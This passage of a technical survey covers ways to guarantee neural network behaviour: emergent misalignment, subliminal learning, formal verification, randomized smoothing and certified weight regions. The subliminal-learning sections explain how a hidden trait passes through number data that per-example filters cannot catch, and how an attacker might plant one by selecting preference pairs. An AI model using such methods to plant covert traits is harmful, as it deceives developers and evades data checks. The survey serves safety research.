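This is technically underspecification too, since "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit a set of insecure programs. But in the parentheses example the researchers knew both rules and where they differed, whereas here nobody had thought to look. It also isn't clear that chance decides the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well without the broad misalignment, and found no strong example. Researchers disagree about why narrow data generalise this way. Some point to a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, others to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process.

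### Numbers that carry a preference

Suppose the developer reads every example and removes anything suspicious. *Subliminal learning* is a case where this fails. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction that it loves, say, wolves, and a request to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
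2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, it did so in up to 50.4%. But the effect was fragile. Removing the standard opening instruction at evaluation cut the figure to about 13%, and the effect never appeared for some animals, such as dolphins.

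Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why numbers can carry a preference at all. Its core is short, and easiest to see with squared error. Teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0+u$. The student then takes one step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be about anything. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $Ju$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the student by about $\eta J^{\top}Ju$. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own is

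$$u\cdot\eta J^{\top}Ju=\eta\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2\;\ge\;0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change $u$, and it moves partly along $u$ whenever that change affects the outputs. If $u$ came from a gradient step on the teacher's own task, the student also improves at that task, to first order, without seeing any of its data. The shared start matters because it gives both models the same $J$, as the derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes explicit. If the two matrices differed, the student could move either along the teacher's change or against it.

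The theorem covers a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it guarantees nothing about a whole training run, where the teacher has moved far from the start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many steps. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three spare outputs with no meaning. The student trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing gets 10%. The student's steps overlapped only slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the overlap was positive 78% of the time. The researchers then removed this overlap from each step, which required knowing which trait to remove. Accuracy fell to 10%, and the student matched the spare outputs just as well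 as before.

Later results differ on how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained small add-on matrices (a common shortcut called LoRA), but not when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect when training all the weights of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M.

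They also showed that a preference can pass from teacher to student without shared starting weights, though sharing them helps a great deal. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of Pythia students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every control student, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise of under one point. The largest rise in this second group was 61 points, so the small median may not justify ignoring the effect.

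Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original preference transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. To the extent that the signal lies in frequencies, no single example contains it, so a filter that judges examples one at a time cannot detect it.

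An attacker may be able to give a model a hidden trait without generating any data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies a method that starts with existing pairs of answers, one marked as better, and keeps the pairs whose "better" answer becomes relatively more likely when a model receives a biasing instruction. Training on the selected pairs strengthens the trait, even in different models. Such selection may be detectable, since the paper's own technique used the selected data to recover instructions that reflect the trait.

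### Effects that do not last

Later training can also undo the intended effect of training data. O'Brien and colleagues compared their data filter with *circuit breaking*, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The protection from circuit breaking wore off quickly under further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the harmful knowledge.

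Filtering the training data also has limits. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect attackers to find good data harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument would be weaker if a suitable dataset could be made more cheaply.

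### The missing theorem

To get a guarantee from the data alone, a developer would need a proved map from dataset to behaviour. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of steps, and let $r$ stand for its random choices. For a training dataset $\mathcal{D}$, a range of inputs $D$ and a set of acceptable outputs $S$, the theorem would state

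$$\forall r,\;\forall x\in D:\quad f\big(x;\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D},r)\big)\in S.$$

A weaker version could allow a small, known fraction of the random choices to fail.

In ordinary linear regression, a formula links the training data to the model's behaviour. With the inputs in a matrix $X$ and the answers in a list $y$, the fitted weights are $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$ whenever that inverse exists. The data then determine the output for every future input, and we can calculate in advance what an extra example would change. Nobody has a comparable result for training large networks. It would probably have to account for depth, weight decay, random seed, data order and stopping point, since all of these changed the outcome in the experiments. The starting model matters too. Zhang and colleagues could predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's internal activations beforehand,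 which helps with forecasting but doesn't prove anything about the next dataset. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtain a result that holds for every dataset, but they do so by restricting the values the weights can take.

More data can still remove an ambiguity that the developer knows about. Adding `())(` and similar sequences to the training set, labelled "false", would rule out Equal-Count for any model that fits them. Many applications need only a low average failure rate, which the developer can then confirm by testing the model on a fresh random sample of the situations in which it will be used.

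Testing can even give certainty if there are few enough inputs. There are about 1.5 trillion sequences of even length up to 40, and networks as small as those of Li and colleagues could in principle process every one. A perfect score would prove that the network follows Nested on all of them, whatever data it was trained on. Nobody can check every possible prompt to a language model, or every real-valued input to an ACAS Xu network.

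## Certifying behaviour over a region of inputs

Formal verification, the part of computer science that proves programs correct, can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Researchers take the finished network, with its weights fixed, and prove that the property holds at every point of a region. The proof does not depend on how the network got its weights. A sound verifier will therefore not certify a network that behaves badly anywhere in the region, whether because training settled on the wrong rule or because someone planted a trigger that no tester would ever hit.

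### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

Most of the networks in this field are built from a simple unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0).$$

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a number $z$, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The neuron is on if $z$ is positive, in which case it outputs $z$, and otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a *polytope*, a flat-sided region such as a polygon in two dimensions. The network therefore divides its input space into polytopes and is linear on each one. If it has two inputs and one output, its graph looks like a sheet of paper folded along straight creases.

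Checking a property on one polytope is easy. It requires solving a linear program, which finds the largest value of a linear function over a flat-sided region, and standard software solves large linear programs quickly. The difficulty is the number of polytopes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, which allows $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Most of these patterns correspond to no input, but many remain. The 50 neurons of the first layer alone can cut the five-dimensional input space into as many as 2,369,936 pieces, according to a classical formula for counting the regions between planes, and the later layers cut those pieces again.

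### A network with two neurons

Verifiers avoid visiting every piece by computing bounds that hold on many pieces together. A tiny network shows how this works and what it costs:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad 0\le x_1,x_2\le 1.$$

The method that takes the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which derives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each layer's values from the previous layer's bounds. Here both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2.

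The true maximum is 1, because $y$ is the distance $|x_1-x_2|$. The method overshoots because it doesn't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs. One neuron reaches 1 only at the corner $(1,0)$ and the other only at $(0,1)$, so they can't both reach 1 on the same input. Replacing the set of values a network can produce with a larger, simpler set is called *relaxation*. It is sound, since anything true of every point in the larger set is true of every point in the smaller one. But a verifier using these bounds could not prove $y\le1.5$ and would have to return "unknown".

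We now split the problem by the sign of $x_1-x_2$. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1 and the second returns 0, so $y\le1$. The other case is the same with the roles exchanged. The two cases cover the whole square, so $y\le1$ everywhere on it. These cases are also the network's two polytopes, the triangles on either side of the diagonal.

Splitting the input square also works. If we divide it into four equal squares and run interval bound propagation on each, we get an upper bound of 1 for all four.

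### Branch and bound

Verifiers turn this into a systematic search called *branch and bound*:

1. Compute bounds over the region. If they satisfy the specification, the region is finished.
2. If they don't, look for an actual input in the region that violates the specification. If there is one, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise split the region, either on the sign of a neuron or by cutting the input box, and repeat the procedure on each part.

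The procedure is sound because the parts cover the original region and each part has its own valid bound. Splitting on neurons also makes it complete for ReLU networks. There are finitely many neurons, and once all their signs are fixed the network is linear, so a linear program can determine exactly whether the property holds. Ideally, a verifier finishes long before it has fixed every sign, and its speed depends largely on which neuron it splits first. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this search as the basis of several advanced tools.

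Splitting helps only because the bounds are approximate, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes in applying the method to neural controllers. The paper also proves that relaxing two parts separately never gives a looser result than relaxing the whole.

### Linear bounds

The best current tools use a better relaxation than intervals. Instead of passing on two numbers for each neuron, they pass on two linear functions of the inputs, one below the neuron's output and one above it. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain the main family of such methods, known as CROWN. If a neuron's weighted sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$, then

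$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

In the two-neuron network $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. Adding the two neurons gives

$$y\;\le\;\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1.$$

The inputs cancel, which gives the exact maximum without any splitting. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the lower bound is $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)(x_1-x_2)$. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a minimum of −1, while equal slopes give the exact minimum, 0. The version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent, the same technique used to train networks.

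In larger networks the terms rarely cancel this way, and tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The linear bounds introduce error only at *unstable* neurons, those whose lower and upper bounds lie on opposite sides of zero. A neuron that is always on or always off over the region needs no relaxation. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the annual verification competition, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, and the rewritten network is harder to verify.

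### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle the ReLU. Their program, Reluplex, temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU function, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into cases for a neuron only when the repairs keep failing. It took from seconds to days on the ACAS Xu problems it solved. The time limit in the 2026 competition was 116 seconds for each of 186 such problems.

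Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and the reason is easy to see. Consider a logical formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The quantity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. One neuron per clause is therefore enough to compute $y_1$, which is 1 minus the number of false clauses. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to detect those. The expression $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and positive in between. Let $y_2$ be the sum of these expressions over all the variables. The network can produce $y_1\ge1$ and $y_2\le0$ together exactly when some assignment of true and false makes every clause true.

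Deciding whether some assignment of values makes a Boolean formula true is the classic NP-complete problem. Because these formulas can be encoded as ReLU networks, a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every formula quickly, which no known algorithm does. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition includes 100 networks built this way, half from formulas with a solution and half from formulas without one. These networks are useful because the right answer is known in advance, which is rare.

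Despite these worst-case results, fast verification may still be possible for the networks people want to use. An aircraft controller is not designed to encode a hard logic problem, and progress on verifying ACAS Xu shows that typical cases can be much easier than the worst case.

### Training a network so that a proof exists

Developers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. *Certified training* lowers an upper bound on the loss over a whole region around each example, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss only at the example itself. With intervals, the bound is computed from the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for each wrong class. The bound has a gradient, so training can lower it. The resulting network tends to have bounds tight enough for a proof.

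Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind. The task is to show that changing each colour value by up to a given amount cannot alter a correct label. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so "2/255" allows each to move up or down by as much as two steps. The figures are percentages of 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Timed out |
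|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

Certification greatly reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". At 8/255, a change most people would barely notice, the certified network is right only 57% of the time.

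Because the verifier timed out on some cases, the first two rows also don't show which network is more robust at that setting. The standard network has the higher share of cases proved safe, but if every unfinished case turned out to be safe, the totals would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

Another way to certify a region is to limit the network's steepness. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Kd$. Suppose a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant $K$ in ordinary Euclidean distance, and at input $x$ the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$. The difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt2\,K$ per unit of distance, so the label cannot change within the radius

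$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

With a margin of 0.6 and $K=1$, the radius is about 0.42. Once $K$ is known, this certificate requires almost no computation and no search.

Getting a small and reliable $K$ is harder. The product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole network. If ten layers each have a constant of 2, the product is 1,024, and the radius in the example falls to 0.0004. This product is often much larger than necessary. For the two-neuron network above, it is about 2.83, twice the true value of 1.41, because it again does not account for the neurons' shared inputs.

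Some researchers therefore build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which covers ten years of this work, calls such networks certifiable by design. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports an architecture that scales to billions, far more than any branch-and-bound tool has handled, with better certified accuracy on standard image benchmarks than earlier systems. It does this by learning orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. However, developers must design the network for certification from the start, and the certificate establishes only that nearby inputs get the same label. *LipNeXt* also notes that attention, the central operation in today's language models, offers no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

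### Smoothing with noise

*Randomized smoothing* gets a similar limit without looking inside the network. Take any classifier, add random bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, and record the label. Do this many times and return the most common label. If the winning label has probability $p$ greater than one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label everywhere within the Euclidean radius

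$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019.

The formula can be explained geometrically. Moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d$. The winning label's probability falls most when the classifier's boundary is a plane perpendicular to that movement. It then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

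Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the label chosen from an earlier, separate sample. By the rule of three, the probability $p$ of that label is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.997)$ is about 2.75, and the radius is 1.37. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation but raises the radius by less than half, to about 2.0. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.37 covers a change of about 6/255 in every number at once, or a much larger change in a few.

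Smoothing works on networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. Black-box testing normally can't rule out a bad output between the tested points, but smoothing can rule one out near a tested point because an average over noise can't change suddenly. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. Each certified answer takes thousands of runs, and noise heavy enough to give a large radius also hides details the classifier needs.

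### How far the tools have come

The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won the verification competition in both 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), finding proofs for 1,982 and violations for 1,182. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, attribute part of its progress to a new technique that discards parts of a region the tool has already shown to be safe. On some control problems, this cut the running time by more than half.

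Vibecheck came second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of whom helps organise the competition, made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a false "the property holds" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a violation. The result is some evidence that AI systems can now write competitive verifiers.

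The same weakness makes it hard to judge tools that don't attempt a proof. SobolBox samples the inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if those outputs are acceptable. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", and SobolBox was credited with 204 of them in 2026. One set of problems is meant to catch such errors and contains violations designed to be hard for standard searches to find.

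Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry, gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple looks for violations and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, although it also returned results on fewer sets of problems.

Participants propose and vote on the problems, and each set has to fit within a limited running time, so the 94% is not a success rate for arbitrary networks. Some proposers also remove easy cases, which lowers the figure. Network size can be a misleading guide to difficulty. The network with 138 million parameters appears in just 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. Difficulty depends on how many neurons become unstable over the region, and a large region can make a small network intractable.

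### Transformers and language models

The competition's problems on image-classifying transformers use very small networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe two, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, simplified to make verification feasible. The networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Attention is the main obstacle to certifying behaviour over a region. For each token, a piece of text or image, the network computes a score for every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is a weighted average. Each weight depends on every score, so an error in bounding one score affects the bounds on all the weights.

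*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this exactly. Given a range for each of $K$ scores, a verifier must find the smallest possible softmax-weighted average. The paper proves that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range, and that only $K+1$ of the $2^K$ combinations of endpoints need checking. For example, suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between −1 and 1. The minimum, about 0.32, comes from giving the first token its highest score and the other two their lowest.

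With this improvement, the share of correctly labelled images that could be certified rose from 20% to 78% for a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, when each pixel could change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. Neither this method nor the older one it was compared with certified anything on artificial attention problems with 32 or more tokens, and a prompt to a language model can contain many thousands. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better using only the separate range of each score, so further progress has to come from tracking how the scores change together.

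In the competition's own language problems, a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters determines whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, or whether a medical question carries a risk. The proof covers the classifier over the boxes around paraphrases mentioned earlier, but not the language model that turns each sentence into numbers. Ladner and colleagues suggest that such a classifier could screen the inputs of a larger system. That would be useful, but the proof would not cover anything the larger system writes.

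Other approaches are at an early stage. The team behind the tool NeuralSAT has a project aimed at large GPT models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes to connect transformers with automata, simple abstract machines whose abilities mathematicians understand well, and to derive guarantees from automata theory.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Manino and colleagues show that rounding, which most proofs ignore, can matter even in a single neuron. In exact arithmetic, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as $x$ grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x\approx15.000003$. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be wrong about the running code, if only by a tiny amount.

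Tools that find bugs in other software do poorly at verifying neural network code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict 11% of the time and an incorrect one 3% of the time. Most could not reliably handle more than one layer.

Rounding has also caused trouble in the competition. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they specified the exact software that decides whether a violation is real. If an input falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001 in the output, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organisers don't count the case against tools that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle the right answer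 in such cases.

Most verifiers also do their own calculations in rounded arithmetic. LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees of their tool, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding error. At least one competitor, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

If someone proved that rounding could change an output by at most 0.001, a property proved with a safety margin of 0.01 would also hold for the running program. But this bound is hard to prove, because it must cover every order in which the hardware might carry out the operations. Szász and colleagues argue that this kind of soundness takes much more computation.

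### Is robustness the same as safety?

Many of these proofs show that a small change to a given input does not alter the network's answer. Even if the proofs are valid, a critic can object that this is the wrong property, because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Certified accuracy also requires the right label, but only for test images that a person has already labelled. For a new image, a verifier can show that the answer is stable but cannot show that it is correct. A car's network may mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and still have a large certified radius for that answer.

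Huang (2026) argues in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* that certificates, margins and attack success rates each capture one aspect of robustness, but none of them alone shows how much of the data becomes vulnerable as the allowed change grows. Ten thousand certified neighbourhoods could contain nearly every image a system will receive, or almost none of them, and we cannot tell which from the certificates.

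Verification researchers can answer that their methods don't require the region to be tied to a particular example. The ACAS Xu rules cover ranges of distance, angle and speed that are meaningful to a pilot. Other specifications compare two inputs. For instance, a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part should give a consistent trend as a sensor reading rises. The most ambitious problems in the competition cover every state a system can be in. For nine control tasks, the verifier must show that a system that starts in a safe state will stay in one under its controller. The same strategy of splitting and bounding works for spacecraft. In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) use it to bound the outcomes of whole trajectories under a neural controller. These are safety properties in the ordinary sense,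 so the objection does not apply to verification as such.

This limitation does apply to most of what verifiers can prove about images and text. The control tasks have between two and six inputs, each with a physical meaning. Cutting every input range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and $10^{3072}$ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. An engineer can also say which ranges of angle and distance count as head-on, but nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that make up "a pedestrian ahead".

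Kaulen and colleagues describe a verification problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They join this controller to a second network, which generates the runway view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can cover a range of positions and headings. The proof then holds for every image the second network can generate over that range, but a real camera may produce others.

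## Confining the weights to a certified region

A developer who relies on a proof over a region of inputs has to rerun the verifier after each fine-tuning and retrain the network if it fails. This may be too slow, or the original data may no longer be available. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give the example of medical devices. US Food and Drug Administration guidelines let developers plan updates, but only if they can show in advance that the updates will be safe.

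If every network in a region of parameter space is certified safe, any training that stays inside that region produces a safe network, whatever the data.

### Turning a region into a safe update

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call an update mechanism *$\delta$-safe* if it keeps average failure on the original task at or below $\delta$ for every new dataset. To build one, they look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region $T$ that contains the current weights $\theta$ and satisfies

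$$\forall\theta'\in T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta.$$

Here $\phi$ and $P$ are again the failure measure and the distribution of situations for the original task. Given such a region, a developer can make any training algorithm $\delta$-safe by replacing the weights after training with the nearest point of $T$, a step called projection. If $T$ is a box, which sets a lower and upper limit for each weight, projection moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest one. A company that releases a model could publish the box with it, and anyone could then check a fine-tuned copy by comparing each weight with its two limits.

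The single point $\theta$ is also a valid region, so the aim is to find a large one. The *maximal* locally invariant domain is the solution of

$$\max_T\;|T|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta\;\text{ for every }\theta'\in T,$$

where $|T|$ is some measure of size, such as volume. If one region contains another, the best network for a new task in the larger region is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.

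### A network with two weights

Take a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and a single fixed input, so that its output is

$$f=b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a).$$

The specification is $f\le1$. The trained weights are $a=b=0.5$, which give an output of 0.25. We want the largest square centred on this point in which every network is safe. If each weight can move by up to $r$, the largest output in the square is $(0.5+r)^2$, which is at most 1 as long as $r\le0.5$. The largest safe square therefore lets both weights range from 0 to 1.

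Now suppose that training on a new task would move the weights to $(2,\,0.25)$. The output would be 0.5, which is safe, but $a=2$ is outside the square. Projection moves the weights to $(1,\,0.25)$ and halves the output to 0.25. This undoes part of what the network learned from the new task, even though the weights already met the specification before projection.

The loss comes from the shape of the region. For positive $a$, the safe weights are all those with $b\le1/a$, and the straight edges of a box cannot match that curve. A different box, with $a$ between 0 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 0.5, is also safe. It has the same area as the square and contains both the starting point and the proposed update. We therefore cannot choose between the boxes by size alone, because the better one depends on where training on the next task will move the weights.

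Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allow *zonotopes*, shapes with slanted sides that can let one weight rise further as another falls. Their experiments use boxes, which are much simpler to compute with.

### Finding a box for a real network

The method certifies a box of weights by applying interval bound propagation to the weights instead of the inputs. It fixes an input, gives every weight an interval, and computes lower and upper bounds on the score for each class. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, then every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box.

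The calculation takes at most four times as much compute as running the network normally, because it uses a fast formula for multiplying intervals. The formula can give a range wider than the true one. For the two-weight network, it gives −0.5 to 1, when the true range is 0 to 1.

To enlarge the box, they maximise

$$|T|+\lambda\Big(\delta-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\phi(T,x_i,y_i)\Big),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the interval bound on the failure measure for example $i$ and $\lambda\ge0$ is a penalty weight. This is a *primal-dual* method, which alternates between two steps. One adjusts the box by gradient ascent. The other raises $\lambda$ when the box breaks the specification and lowers it when there is room to spare. In the two-weight example, a square with $r=0.6$ has a largest output of 1.21, so $\lambda$ rises until the square shrinks again.

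The search can stop with a box that is slightly too large. It also must use a smooth stand-in for accuracy, because accuracy has no useful gradient. For both reasons, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify the finished box separately, using true accuracy.

They found that a larger box was not always more useful. The search was still enlarging the box after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for the next task appeared early. Later steps seemed to add space mainly for weights that hardly affect the output. They therefore save boxes throughout the search, and during later training they project the proposed weights onto whichever saved box is nearest or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

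If the network learns several tasks in sequence, each task gets its own box, and later training has to stay in the intersection of all the boxes. Every network in the intersection meets every specification, but the intersection can only shrink as tasks are added, which can limit further learning. A developer who keeps some examples from earlier tasks can avoid this by computing a new box around the latest weights.

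### From a sample to the whole distribution

The certificate so far covers $N$ examples, whereas the definition concerns the average over $P$. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues account for the difference with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one. For a failure measure between 0 and 1 and a confidence of $1-\beta$, the certified average on the sample has to be at most

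$$\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 1.2 percentage points. To promise an accuracy of at least 90%, the developer must certify about 91.2% on the sample.

This works only if the examples played no part in choosing the box, because the search could otherwise favour boxes that happen to suit them. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) state this condition for a related calculation in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, where they fix the region before looking at the validation data. If the developer saves ten boxes and later picks whichever suits the new task, the sample has to support ten claims at once, which raises the correction to 1.6 points.

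### Results on images and text

The main experiments test whether a network forgets old tasks as it learns new ones. In the MNIST version, a small network learns the ten handwritten digits in five pairs. The researchers ran it 100 times in each of three settings. In the easiest, the network was told which pair a digit belonged to, and every method designed to prevent forgetting kept its accuracy. When the network had to say whether a digit was odd or even, or identify it among all the digits seen so far, average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. The certified method performed about as well as the others in these harder settings, and it retained the first task better in the odd-or-even version. It also gave a lower bound on accuracy that held for any later training within the box.

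Training on two tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 for ordinary training. Finding the box took about 13 of the 43 seconds.

The choice of box had a large effect on how well the network learned the second pair of digits. With an ordinary box, accuracy on that pair was only 20%. The researchers then used a few examples from that pair to estimate which weights it would need, and froze 82.5% of the weights so that the box could grow along the rest. Accuracy rose to 73%, though with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points across 15 runs. When they froze 95%, accuracy fell to 7% or less. Without examples from the second pair, the best accuracy was 39%. As with the two-weight network, choosing a useful box requires some advance knowledge of what the model will have to learn.

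For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained an 18-layer image network on the first task, then froze most of it and certified only the classifier on top. When the task was to separate animals from other objects, the certified method had higher measured accuracy than the alternatives, but its guaranteed minimum was lower than the alternatives' measured accuracy. Such a gap is normal because the guarantee has to hold for the worst network in the certified region.

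The text experiments used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings from each of five models to detect hate speech in one dataset, certified a box around its weights, and updated it on five other datasets. The box guaranteed a non-trivial minimum accuracy on the original data but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. Results were similar for a classifier of sentiment in English reviews that was updated on other languages. This classifier roughly matched an uncertified method, elastic weight consolidation, and occasionally beat it.

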